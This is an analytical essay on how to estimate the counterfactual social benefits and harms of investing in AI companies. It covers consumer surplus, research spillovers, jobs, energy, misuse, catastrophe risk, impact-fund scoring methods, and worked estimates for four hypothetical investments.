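GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) applies the rule to a real grant. In January 2022, GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommended $5 million for PATH, a health non-profit, to prepare parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi for a malaria vaccine. It expected the international vaccine fund Gavi to support a rollout there in January 2024 anyway, so it credited the grant with only one year of vaccination. Coverage reached 69% of eligible children in 2023 and 77% in 2024. If coverage would otherwise have followed the same path a year later, the grant raised it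 by 69 percentage points in 2023 and by 8 in 2024. These gains total 77 points, which is equivalent to one year of vaccination at the 2024 level.

GiveWell checked its assumption afterwards with the people who would have run the later rollout. Gavi's head of malaria vaccines called January 2024 a conservative estimate of the earliest start, while staff at the World Health Organization thought late 2023 was possible. If the rollout had started in October 2023, the average lead across the three countries would fall from about 12 months to 9, reducing the benefit by a quarter. An AI investor could similarly ask researchers at competing labs how close they were to the same result.

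Without their discoverers, some scientific discoveries would have come much later and others only slightly later. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, a forum essay, points out that Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772 and Priestley found it independently in 1774, so Scheele brought the discovery forward by at most two years. One reader objected that the second group's work is not wasted, because people who nearly made a discovery themselves understand it better and can build on it sooner. If so, two labs that reach the same result a month apart may together add more than one month's progress.

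### Profits and users' gains

Profits are a real benefit to a company's owners, but usually a small part of an innovation's value to society. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept about 2% of the social value of their innovations in the second half of the twentieth century. Some later papers put the share at 3%. At 2%, $1 billion of profit would correspond to about $50 billion of social value. But Nordhaus's figure is an average over decades of innovations, many of which competitors had long since copied, so multiplying one AI company's profits by 50 would not give a reliable estimate of its social value. That method would also classify Anthropic as harmful because it made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

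Most of the other 98% goes to users as *consumer surplus*, the value that people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would, hypothetically, give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for sums from $1 to $500. They estimated that users would need $124.50 on average, though half would accept about $11. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year as of March 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

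These totals may be too low, because 12% of users refused even $500 and the calculation ignores any value above that. They also leave out companies' profits, faster scientific discovery, and harms such as addiction or lost expertise. People's answers about imaginary offers may differ from what they would do with real money.

The totals measure the loss of every AI tool at once, which is the larger problem for an investor. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggests that many people could switch easily. A company with a fifth of the market would account for about $37 billion of the $183 billion. If it disappeared and its users could get 95% of that value from a rival, they would lose only about $1.8 billion.

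Timing reduces the figure in a similar way. Suppose an investor had brought the whole path of AI progress forward by 16 hours, the earlier estimate for a lasting $1 billion a year. Users would have reached each later level of value 16 hours sooner, but they would also have left each earlier level 16 hours sooner. From July 2025 to July 2026, the American gain would have been:

16 hours × ($183 billion − $116 billion) a year ≈ $122 million

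Using the full $183 billion would give $334 million, nearly three times too high. Later years would add their own growth. But even $122 million may overstate the benefit of better models, because some of the growth came from new users. Between March and July 2026, the value per user fell slightly, so all the growth came from wider use.

### Knowledge that spreads and business that moves

When one company invents something, other companies can benefit by learning from it, but they can also lose customers to the inventor. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated these two effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*. They treated companies as technologically close if they held patents in the same fields, and as rivals if they sold in the same industries. A company tends to gain from research by technologically close companies and lose from research by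 rivals. In their data on American companies, the gains were larger than the losses, and society's return on research was at least twice the private return.

In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) extended the data to 2015 and estimated that an extra dollar of research earns society 58% a year and the company that pays for it 14%. If rivals' losses had been larger than the spillovers, companies could have been spending too much on research, as in an arms race.

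Frontier AI companies learn from one another quickly, which raises the benefit to others, and they sell similar products, which raises the losses to rivals. The data end before ChatGPT's release and come from many industries, so they can't show which effect is stronger in AI.

When a new model takes business from rivals, their losses offset some of its developer's gain. If the model earns its developer $1 billion in profit and costs rivals $800 million, owners as a group gain $200 million. Users gain only the improvement over the models they used before. If competition also forces prices down, users gain what the companies lose on existing sales, so an evaluator must count both the gain and the loss.

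Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid having to separate these effects by looking at the whole economy. They imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then continues with exactly the same projects. The country saves a year's research spending, but it reaches every later level of income a year late. The average return on a dollar of research is therefore:

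(*g* ÷ *r*) ÷ research spending as a share of GDP

Here *g* is the yearly growth in income per person that research produces, and *r* is the discount rate. With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7% of GDP, a dollar of research produces $13.30 of benefit.

This assumes that research causes all the growth and that nothing else is needed to use it. A better method of training AI is worth little without chips to run it on, so for AI the evaluator should probably include capital spending in the cost. Jones and Summers find that doing so lowers the average return to between $4.00 and $5.30. (The range depends on how much of the country's capital spending counts.)

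An investor also needs the *marginal* return, the benefit of one more dollar, which can be lower than the average if researchers pursue the best ideas first or duplicate each other's work. In one of Jones and Summers' models, it equals the average return multiplied by:

σ ÷ (1 + (σ − θ) × *g* ÷ *r*)

Here, σ is the percentage by which research output rises when research effort rises by 1%, and θ measures how much earlier discoveries help with later ones. If σ is 0.45 and θ is 0.5, the factor is 0.46, so the return falls from $13.30 to $6.10. The same factor reduces $5.30 to about $2.40, which is probably a better starting point for AI than the better-known, larger numbers.

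| Estimate | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Innovators keep about 2% of the value | Average over past innovations |
| Jones and Summers, research only | $13.30 per dollar | Average dollar of research |
| Jones and Summers, with capital | $4.00 to $5.30 per dollar | Average dollar of research and capital |
| Jones and Summers, more research | $3.70 to $11.40 per dollar | Marginal dollar of research |
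| Lucking and colleagues | 58% a year for society, 14% for the company | Marginal dollar of research |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | $183 billion a year | All generative AI for US users |

These estimates cover either research or AI as a whole. None of them subtracts the risk of a catastrophe, and GDP can rise after an accident because repairs count as output. The estimates also overlap, so adding users' gains to the return on research would count some benefits twice.

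### Jobs and wages

The evidence on lost jobs is mixed. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a Stanford study that found that the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, such as software engineering, fell 16% between 2022 and 2025. It also cites a 2026 study that disputes whether AI was the cause, because hiring for such jobs had already started to weaken. The evidence on freelancers is clearer. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites research showing that freelancers in occupations exposed to text and image generators lost both work and pay after those tools came out.

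Only part of a lost wage is a loss to society, because the employer keeps the money. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) treats wages in its model of automation as transfers between owners and workers that cancel out, leaving only the real cost of the work. Suppose a company replaces a worker who earns $60,000 a year with AI that costs $10,000. The worker is unemployed for six months and then finds a job at $50,000 a year.

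In the first year, the company gains $50,000 and the worker loses $35,000, so society gains $15,000. In the second year, the worker loses only $10,000, and society gains $40,000. But if the evaluator thinks a dollar matters twice as much to the worker as to the company's owners, the first year becomes a net loss equivalent to $20,000. These figures leave out the distress of losing a job, which many people would count heavily.

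If another AI product would have replaced the worker three months later, the investor is responsible for three months of the change, including both the employer's savings and the worker's losses. Losing the job three months earlier can still do the worker much more harm, for example if it happens during a recession.

### Energy and pollution

An evaluator who has already subtracted AI companies' electricity bills from their profits should count only the harms that this electricity use causes other people, such as pollution and delays in getting a grid connection. Marciniak reports that some housing developers in West London heard in 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for electricity, partly because data centres had taken up capacity.

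Higher electricity bills are harder to classify because they can include both real costs and transfers. A Virginia study that Marciniak describes found that data centres were paying their full cost of service, but that future demand could add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly costs. The part that pays for new power lines is a real cost. Any part that only raises power companies' profits is a transfer, though it still harms poor households.

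The 26-megawatt data centre that $1 billion builds would use about 228,000 megawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly. Assuming for illustration that each megawatt-hour releases 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide and each tonne does $200 of harm, the pollution does about $18 million of harm a year. If the investor's money only allows one company to rent chips that a rival would have used, the extra pollution is close to zero.

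### Misuse and catastrophe

More capable models can help both attackers and defenders. ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* reports that Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model after finding that it could identify thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and exploit them within hours. Defenders can use such a model to repair the flaws if they get it before attackers, who can use it to steal data. An investor who speeds up a company's models without changing who gets them first may bring the repairs and the thefts forward by the same amount.

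When counting the harm from criminals' use of a model, evaluators should subtract the harm they could have done with other models. If an equally capable model without safeguards is already available, releasing another adds little harm. If a company is the first to release a model with a dangerous ability, it may be responsible for all the harm that ability causes until another model has it.

Catastrophe needs a separate entry because even a tiny change in its probability can outweigh all the other benefits and harms. Suppose an investment appears to produce $50 million of benefits. If the evaluator counts only the 8 billion people now alive and values each life at $5 million, raising the risk of human extinction by 1 in 800 million would cancel that benefit, and lowering it by the same amount would double it. Nobody can measure a change that small, but leaving it out amounts to assuming it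 is zero.

A company's accounts can't settle the matter, partly because others bear most of the hazard it creates. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) compares the private and social returns to AI capacity. In one example, human welfare is highest when capacity is about 14% below the level that competing owners choose. In a two-sector version, however, adding capacity can raise welfare, so even a model built around misalignment does not always imply that less investment is better.

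An evaluation can report the ordinary benefits and the catastrophe estimate separately, and state what change in the probability of catastrophe would reverse its conclusion. Readers who disagree about the risk can then see whether their own estimates would change the conclusion.

### Claiming the same benefit several times

Suppose six foundations each put $10 million into a startup that needs exactly $60 million, and the startup saves 600 lives. If any one of them had declined, the startup would have closed and saved no one. Each foundation can truthfully say that the 600 lives would not have been saved without its $10 million, but adding up their claims gives a total of 3,600 lives.

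Dividing the lives in proportion to the money gives each foundation 100, which adds up to the correct total. This is a reasonable way to report results but a poor way to decide whether to invest, because an investor in an oversubscribed round would get a share of the credit despite changing nothing.

A foundation deciding whether to join should count all 600 lives, but it should also subtract what the other five could have done with the $50 million that its joining commits them to spend. If that money would have saved 400 lives elsewhere, the foundation's decision saves 200, before subtracting what its own $10 million could have done. Investors who boast of *crowding in* other people's money often leave out this cost.

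Hillebrandt and Halstead found several such errors in a 2017 report by the impact fund Acumen. The fund said it had invested $22.1 million in energy companies that prevented 6.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, and had attracted another $104.5 million from other investors. It compared its own costs with the companies' total benefits and didn't establish whether the other investors would have invested anyway. Acumen supplied about 17% of the combined money, so its proportional share of the reduction would be 1.1 million tonnes. The report also left out staff costs, which Hillebrandt and Halstead estimated at roughly $13.5 million over ten years.

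They then compared the investment with giving the $22.1 million to climate charities. At $1 a tonne, donations would have prevented about 22 million tonnes, far more than Acumen claimed. But the result depends on the charities' cost per tonne, which they estimated at anywhere from $0.10 to $10. At $10, donations would have prevented 2.2 million tonnes, and Acumen's original figure would be higher. They still prefer donations in that case, but only because they expect corrections to reduce Acumen's figure at least tenfold. Acumen also expected to get its money back and could invest it again.

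A simpler mistake is to measure benefit by counting users, because some people benefit much more than others. The AI survey found that half of users would give up every AI tool of this kind for a month for about $11. Many of the rest could switch to another company's product. A tool that helps 10,000 people with a rare disease may do more good than one that saves 10 million people a few seconds each.

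### How impact funds score companies

Impact investors have two well-known ways to score companies. One is the *five dimensions of impact*, which came out of discussions among more than 2,000 organisations. The Government Outcomes Lab lists the dimensions as which outcome a company affects, who experiences it, how much it changes, what the company or investor contributes beyond what would have happened anyway, and the risk that the result differs from expectations.

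The fourth dimension, contribution, covers the counterfactual. Impact Frontiers, which maintains the framework, defines a company's contribution as the difference between what people experience and what they would have experienced without the company. Its *Investor Contribution Definitions & Strategies* (2023), a consultation draft, treats the investor's contribution separately and allows it to be negative. These distinctions are right, but investors still have to estimate both contributions. USAID's *IRIS+ and the Five Dimensions of Impact* suggests comparing a company with market benchmarks when there is no control group. A benchmark could show that an AI tutor teaches better than the average tutor, but it would not show whether the students would otherwise have had an average tutor.

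The *impact multiple of money* expresses the forecast as a single number, the estimated social value per dollar invested. The Rise Fund, an impact fund run by the private equity firm TPG, developed it with two advisory groups to assess investments before committing money. ImpactAlpha's *Can we put a dollar value on impact?* reports that the fund requires a multiple of at least 2.5. According to Trellis, the fund gave the education technology company EverFi a multiple of 5, based on $1.1 billion of social value. The Stanford Social Innovation Review explains that the method also uses an "impact realization index" to lower forecasts that rest on weak evidence.

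The Rise Fund invested in Dodla Dairy, an Indian company that buys milk from more than 220,000 small farmers, and expected farm families' yearly incomes to rise from $425 to $735. The forecast benefit depends on what those incomes would have been without the investment. If every farmer gained the full $310, the total would be about $68 million a year. If incomes would have reached $600 anyway, the investment would add only $135 per farmer, or about $30 million a year.

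| Error | Five dimensions | Impact multiple of money |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit would have come anyway | Covered by contribution, if someone estimates it well | Avoided only if the forecast subtracts it |
| Several investors claim the whole effect | Separates company from investor, but doesn't divide the credit | Avoided if each fund counts only its ownership share |
| Users reached count as benefit | Covers the size and length of the change | Requires a dollar value for the outcome |
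| The money had other uses | Not covered | Allows comparisons between investments, but only those the fund has scored |
| A small chance of catastrophe | Fits under risk, but easy to leave out | Lowering uncertain benefits doesn't add a harm |

For example, an AI tutoring company might have raised $25 million, including $10 million from an impact fund that now owns 40%. The fund forecasts $100 million of social value, then cuts the forecast to $70 million because the evidence is weak. The fund's 40% share is $28 million, or 2.8 times its investment, so the deal passes.

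Now suppose that similar tutors would have given students 75% of the value anyway, and that the fund's *a* is 0.2 because other investors would have replaced most of its money. If the company's social value rises in proportion to its funding, the multiple falls to 2.8 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.14. The fund may still get its $10 million back with a profit, so the low multiple doesn't make the deal a waste. But a fund that compared only the original multiples could easily choose this company over a less popular one with twice the real effect.

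Many funds don't make these corrections. According to a series on impact investing published by illuminem, investors focus on whether something changed and pay little attention to whether they caused the change or whether it would have happened anyway. Published accounts of AI investments have a similar gap. ImpactAlpha reports that the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation gained greater visibility into the industry, and that their combined $5 million stake in Anthropic grew about 30-fold. The growth gives them about $145 million more for grants, but it isn't evidence that their purchase improved AI.

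Other impact funds choose AI companies partly by category. Mozilla Ventures, a $35 million fund for safe and inclusive AI, has made about 55 investments, including in Credo AI and Fiddler AI. Mike Kubzansky, the outgoing head of Omidyar Network, plans a fund for products such as algorithm audits and deepfake detection. A category like "trustworthy AI" covers the *what* in the five dimensions, but not whether the company would have found money elsewhere or whether its customers would have bought a similar product.

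### Frontier developers, applied AI and safety companies

The benefits and harms that matter most depend on the kind of company. For a frontier developer, they are the value of general AI progress arriving sooner, the knowledge that spreads to rivals, and any change in the risk of catastrophe. A list of the company's satisfied customers is less informative, because most of them could use a competitor's model. An evaluator who credits an investor with a share of every drug, program and business that the company's models helped to create will greatly overstate the benefit.

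A company that applies existing models has a much smaller effect on the frontier, so its direct benefits matter more. Suppose one startup builds a general writing assistant and another builds a tool that helps rural clinics diagnose a neglected disease. Model developers will probably add better writing features within months, but the clinics might wait five years for another tool. If each product creates $10 million of value a year, a three-month lead for the writing assistant is worth $2.5 million and a five-year lead for the clinic tool is worth $50 million.

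Applied companies still fund frontier developers through the fees they pay for models. Suppose an additional $10 million of investment leads a startup to spend $3 million more on these fees, and the developer keeps half of that after running costs. The developer then has $1.5 million more for research, which is 15% of what a direct, entirely additional investment of $10 million would have provided.

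For a company that sells safety testing, the benefit depends on what developers do with the results. Testing can protect the public by stopping a dangerous release, but it may also reassure regulators and let a developer release a model a month sooner. The investor should count both effects and find out whether developers change models that fail the test. If developers only advertise good results, the benefit could be small.

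A security product can benefit its customer more than it benefits society, because attackers may move to another target. If a bank becomes harder to attack and the attackers turn to a hospital instead, the hospital's loss offsets much of the bank's gain. Repairing a flaw in software that both use protects all of its users. An investor choosing between two equally profitable security companies would therefore usually do more good by funding the one that repairs shared software, especially if nobody else was about to find the same flaws.

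## A worked evaluation of four AI investments

The central estimates are that buying $10,000 of listed shares speeds up AI by less than a thousandth of a second, and investing $100 million in a popular late round speeds it up by about half a minute. Seed money for a new frontier lab could speed it up far more, because it has a small chance of adding a competitor. Seed money for a safety-testing company could speed AI up or slow it down. Most of the inputs are judgements, so the results are a better guide to which inputs matter than to the exact size of any effect.

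### What a day is worth

Each of three views gives a different value to *v*, measured in expected lives among the 8 billion people now alive:

- *Sooner is better.* AI has a 5% risk of killing everyone, and the risk falls by 10% a year. On the earlier assumptions about cures for ageing, a day sooner saves about 46,500 lives on balance.
- *Timing is neutral.* The benefits and dangers of speed cancel out, so *v* is zero.
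- *Sooner is worse.* The risk is 20% and falls at the same rate. A day sooner costs about 325,500 lives.

The choice of 5% and 20% is a judgement, and some models imply much greater harm. Gan defines the value of a month as the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. For racing labs it is 8.3% if the risk of catastrophe is 75%, and 1.7% if the risk is 25%. Multiplying by the chance of survival and dividing by the days in a month gives about 0.07 and 0.04 percentage points of risk per day, or 5.5 million and 3.4 million expected deaths. In the same model, faster development is safer if safety research yields no new knowledge, because slower development then only adds months of exposure to danger and the value of a month is negative.

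The alternative use of the money is a charity that saves one life for every $5,000, which is also a judgement.

### Inputs and results

For the first two investments, *s* is based on the estimate that a lasting increase in investment of $1 billion a year brings AI progress forward by 16 hours. Most investors pay only once, so the central value is 4.5 hours, the part of that lead that remains after a year. The low value is about one hour, the part that remains after two years. The high value is 32 hours, which assumes that the increase lasts and that only frontier companies' compute counts.

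| Investment | Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000, listed shares | *a* | 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | Cost-of-capital formula; judgement about budgets |
| | *s* | 1 | 4.5 | 32 | Compute growth; judgement about how long the lead lasts |
| | *r* | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Judgement, from models of rivals |
| $100 million, late round | *a* | 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 | Judgement, from the funding-round formula |
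| | *s* | 1 | 4.5 | 32 | As for listed shares |
| | *r* | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Judgement, from models of rivals |
| $20 million, new lab | *a* | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | Judgement, from the funding-round formula |
| | *s* | 12 | 120 | 1,200 | Gan's fourth lab; judgement about the chance of success |
| | *r* | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | Judgement, from the effect of hiring |
| $5 million, safety testing | *a* | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | Judgement about other investors |
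| | *s* | −200 | 0.7 | 200 | Judgement about how developers use tests |
| | *r* | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | Judgement about whether rivals follow |

Here *s* is measured in hours per additional $1 billion so the four cases can be compared. Nobody could invest $1 billion in the safety-testing company and expect 200 hours.

Multiplying the inputs gives the time gained. The low result uses all the low values and the high result uses all the high values, so each is less likely than any one of its inputs. The exception is safety testing, where *s* can be negative, so both results use the high values of *a* and *r*.

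| Investment | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000, listed shares | 0 | 0.3 milliseconds | 35 milliseconds |
| $100 million, late round | 0 | 32 seconds | 58 minutes |
| $20 million, new lab | 22 seconds | 36 minutes | 1 day |
| $5 million, safety testing | 1 hour lost | 4 seconds | 1 hour |

The next table converts the central times into lives and compares them with donating the whole sum now.

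| Investment | Sooner is better | Timing is neutral | Sooner is worse | Same money donated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000, listed shares | +0.0002 | 0 | −0.001 | 2 |
| $100 million, late round | +17 | 0 | −122 | 20,000 |
| $20 million, new lab | +1,160 | 0 | −8,100 | 4,000 |
| $5 million, safety testing | +2 | 0 | −14 | 1,000 |

An investor who would otherwise have donated the money and will keep the proceeds should subtract the whole last column. None of the four investments then has a net benefit at the central values, even if sooner is better. An investor who will donate the proceeds should subtract only the difference between giving now and giving later. If the investment grows just fast enough to make up for the delay, that difference is zero, and the choice depends on the speed effect, *T*, *N* and any extra profit.

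### $10,000 of listed shares

The central *a* of 0.002 comes from applying Berk and van Binsbergen's formula to AI companies. The high value assumes that only a tenth of other investors trade actively. The definition of the targeted companies matters less. When Berk and van Binsbergen instead define them as the companies that no socially conscious fund holds, their estimate rises only from 0.44 to 0.79 basis points.

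A small investor could also have bought shares directly from Anthropic, which set aside up to 20% of its IPO for retail buyers (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). An unnamed early investor said demand was ten times the number of shares available, compared with six times in other reports (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). With that much unmet demand, Anthropic could have replaced a $10,000 buyer without lowering the price.

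*T* is too small to estimate. *N* is worth about 28 cents, a thousandth of the earlier estimate for $10 million of Anthropic votes. *P* could easily be larger than the speed effect. Someone who bought $10,000 of shares in the offering had gained about $700 by the next day's close of $88.91. Donating that gain would save 0.14 lives, over 100 times the central estimate of lives lost if sooner is worse. However, the buyer they displaced would have made the same gain.

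*Investing in light of AI risk* suggests that the effect might become perceptible if enough people avoided these shares. Under the central values, AI would arrive about five minutes later if a million people each kept $10,000 out. For one person, even if *a* were 1, the speed effect of investing $10,000 would be a loss of 0.6 lives if sooner is worse, whereas donating the money could save two.

### $100 million in a late round

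Recent rounds at the leading labs are so large that $100 million is a minor contribution. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, 650 times this investor's contribution, at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). In February, OpenAI announced $110 billion from three companies: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026).

OpenAI's autumn round was less clearly oversubscribed. The company had raised $11 billion by 6 November and might raise another $9 billion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). It had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but accepted $1.25 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). Fortune (2026) had reported in June that OpenAI's existing shares were less in demand.

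A price cut suggests that replacing an investor had become harder, though it doesn't show that OpenAI raised less money. With an *a* of 0.2 and the central values of *s* and *r*, the gain is about five minutes instead of 32 seconds. The low *s* is more plausible for a lab like Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand in October, because more cash might not change its research at all.

There is no good reason to assign a number to *T*, because the same lab would almost certainly exist and follow the same policies without this investor. *N* is probably small too, since a $100 million stake in a $1 trillion company is 0.01%. A respected AI safety funder should still consider whether its name would help the lab recruit.

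### What would outweigh the late round's speed effect?

If timing is neutral or sooner is better, the speed effect needs no offset. If sooner is worse, the central estimate is a loss of 122 lives, which would take about $610,000 in donations to offset at $5,000 per life saved. These donations would have to be on top of what the investor would have given after holding a different investment.

| Time gained | Extra donations needed if a day costs 325,500 lives | If a day costs 5.5 million lives |
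|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds (central) | $0.6 million | $10 million |
| 58 minutes (high) | $65 million | $1.1 billion |

The smallest figure is only 0.6% of the investment, but an investor cannot count on even that much extra profit. The 2022 analysis of mission hedging assumed that AI shares would return about four percentage points a year less than an equally risky worldwide portfolio. On $100 million, that shortfall would be about $4 million in the first year.

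*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper written mostly by AI, offers one explanation for lower returns. In its model, investors buy AI shares to protect themselves in case advanced AI reduces what they can afford to consume. They pay more for the shares because of this protection, so a donor who invests in them has less profit to give away.

The value of the donations matters as much as the profits. If a dollar given to AI safety does 100 times as much good as one given to the $5,000-a-life charity, the investor needs only about $6,000 of extra profit to offset the central loss. A similar argument concluded that investing in AI and donating the gains was over 100 times better. The forum post *ashl's shortform* objected that this result relied heavily on assumptions about METR's contribution to a possible pause in AI development. Companies may also get a high return on political spending,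 with perhaps 20-to-1 leverage from lobbying.

An investor's influence could offset the speed effect directly by slowing the lab down. In Gan's baseline, a lab that moves one percentage point of its compute out of capability research finishes about 3.3 days later. If the whole industry followed, a 1-in-9,000 chance of causing this would cancel out the central estimate of 32 seconds. The high estimate of 58 minutes would require a 1-in-84 chance, which is implausible for an investor without a board seat. These odds don't depend on *v*, because both effects are changes in timing.

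### $20 million for a new frontier lab

A new lab can't build a frontier model with $20 million. Woodward and Rogoyski report that frontier costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so the lab would have to raise far more later. The lab would affect the speed of AI development mainly through the chance that it becomes another serious competitor.

In Gan's scenario, each extra percentage point of probability that a fourth lab joins the race is worth about a day. The central *s* assumes that a fully funded seed round gives the lab a 1-in-1,000 chance of reaching the frontier, worth 2.4 hours. The low and high values assume 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. All three chances are judgements. They already include the later funding that early money might attract, so *a* should exclude it. Gan's figure already accounts for existing labs racing harder. The lower values of *r* allow only for staff and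 chips that the new lab takes from them.

The lab could also matter without reaching the frontier if others copy its methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a method that makes training 10% more efficient would advance progress by at most 27 days, so a 1-in-300 chance of finding it gives an expected gain of about two hours. That gain is close to the central estimate, but it assumes nobody else would have found the method soon.

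A high *a* is plausible because the founders aren't famous, but startups can raise money without fame. Prime Intellect, a two-year-old company that helps businesses build AI agents, raised $130 million in July at a valuation of $1 billion (Dina, 2026, in *AI money watch*). Such funding may become scarcer if AI shares fall; AIAIAI.FYI's *Money & deals* summarises a New York Times report that a falling Anthropic share price could slow investment in younger technology companies.

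The table may understate the harm if the new lab makes the race more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a fourth lab raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. Multiplying this increase of six percentage points by the 1-in-1,000 chance and the central *a* and *r* gives about 120,000 expected deaths. An evaluator who accepts this scenario should use that figure instead of the table's 8,100, because most of the added risk comes from speed.

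*T* could be positive if the new lab displaced a less careful one, but little-known founders have no record to suggest that it would. A seed investor might get a board seat, but the seat would matter for frontier safety only if the lab succeeded. *P* also depends mostly on that rare outcome. If success would make the stake worth $10 billion, its expected value is $10 million, enough to save 2,000 lives through donations. Donating the original $20 million instead could have saved 4,000.

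### $5 million for safety testing

A safety-testing company affects AI progress mainly through what developers do with its results. The central value of *s* excludes this effect and includes only the model fees the company pays, using the earlier example in which 15% of an applied company's funding reached a developer's research budget. The extreme values are based on a 1% chance that the tests speed up or delay the frontier by four days.

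Here *T* probably matters much more than speed. Better testing can make safety research more productive, though developers may use some of that safety to move faster. Gan calculates that if safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But in Gan's calculation, racing labs respond by raising the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

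Donating the $5 million would save 1,000 lives. For the investment to match this with an *a* of 0.6, the company would have to make the whole industry's safety research about one part in 1.7 million more productive. That seems achievable, but nobody could measure it, and the calculation assumes a very high level of risk.

An investor with relevant expertise could add some impact through *N*, for example by persuading the company to publish failed tests. *P* reduces the cost compared with a grant. If the trustees expect to recover $3 million on average and donate it, only the other $2 million, equivalent to 400 lives, counts as spent.

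### What to find out before investing

The verdict on the listed shares depends most on what the investor would otherwise do with the $10,000, since no plausible value of *a*, *s* or *r* makes the speed effect important. The verdict on the late round is most sensitive to *a*, and the sign of its speed effect depends on *v*. For the new lab, the most important input is the chance of reaching the frontier, which varies 100-fold between the low and high cases. The value of the testing company depends mainly on whether developers change their models after a bad result.

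| Question | Input | How to use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who else bid, for how much and at what price? | *a* | If unfilled bids at the same price cover the investor's sum, use a value near zero |
| What would the company cut if the round were smaller? | *a*, *s* | If it would only hold less cash, the speed effect is close to zero |
| How much of the money goes to existing shareholders? | *a* | Leave out the part that never reaches the company |
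| How long would the company's cash last without the round? | *a*, *s* | A short period makes each additional dollar matter more |
| Where will the new staff and chips come from? | *r* | Lower the estimate if they come from other frontier labs |
| Has a failed test ever delayed or changed a model? | *s*, *T* | Without an example, assume a small benefit |
| What rights come with the shares? | *N* | Count only rights that a replacement investor would not use in the same way |
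| When can the investor sell? | *P* | Leave out profits that arrive too late to fund useful work |

An investor considering a $100 million investment can ask the lab for its list of bids and its spending plan for a smaller round. Suppose the plan cuts $100 million of experiments and the list includes no other bidder at any price. Then *a* is 1, the central gain rises from 32 seconds to 27 minutes, and the extra donations needed to offset it rise from $0.6 million to about $30 million. If another investor has already offered to take the shares at the same price, the gain and the offsetting donations both fall to zero.

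A $10,000 investor can't see the bids, but a company's public registration statement describes the voting rights and any shares that existing holders plan to sell.
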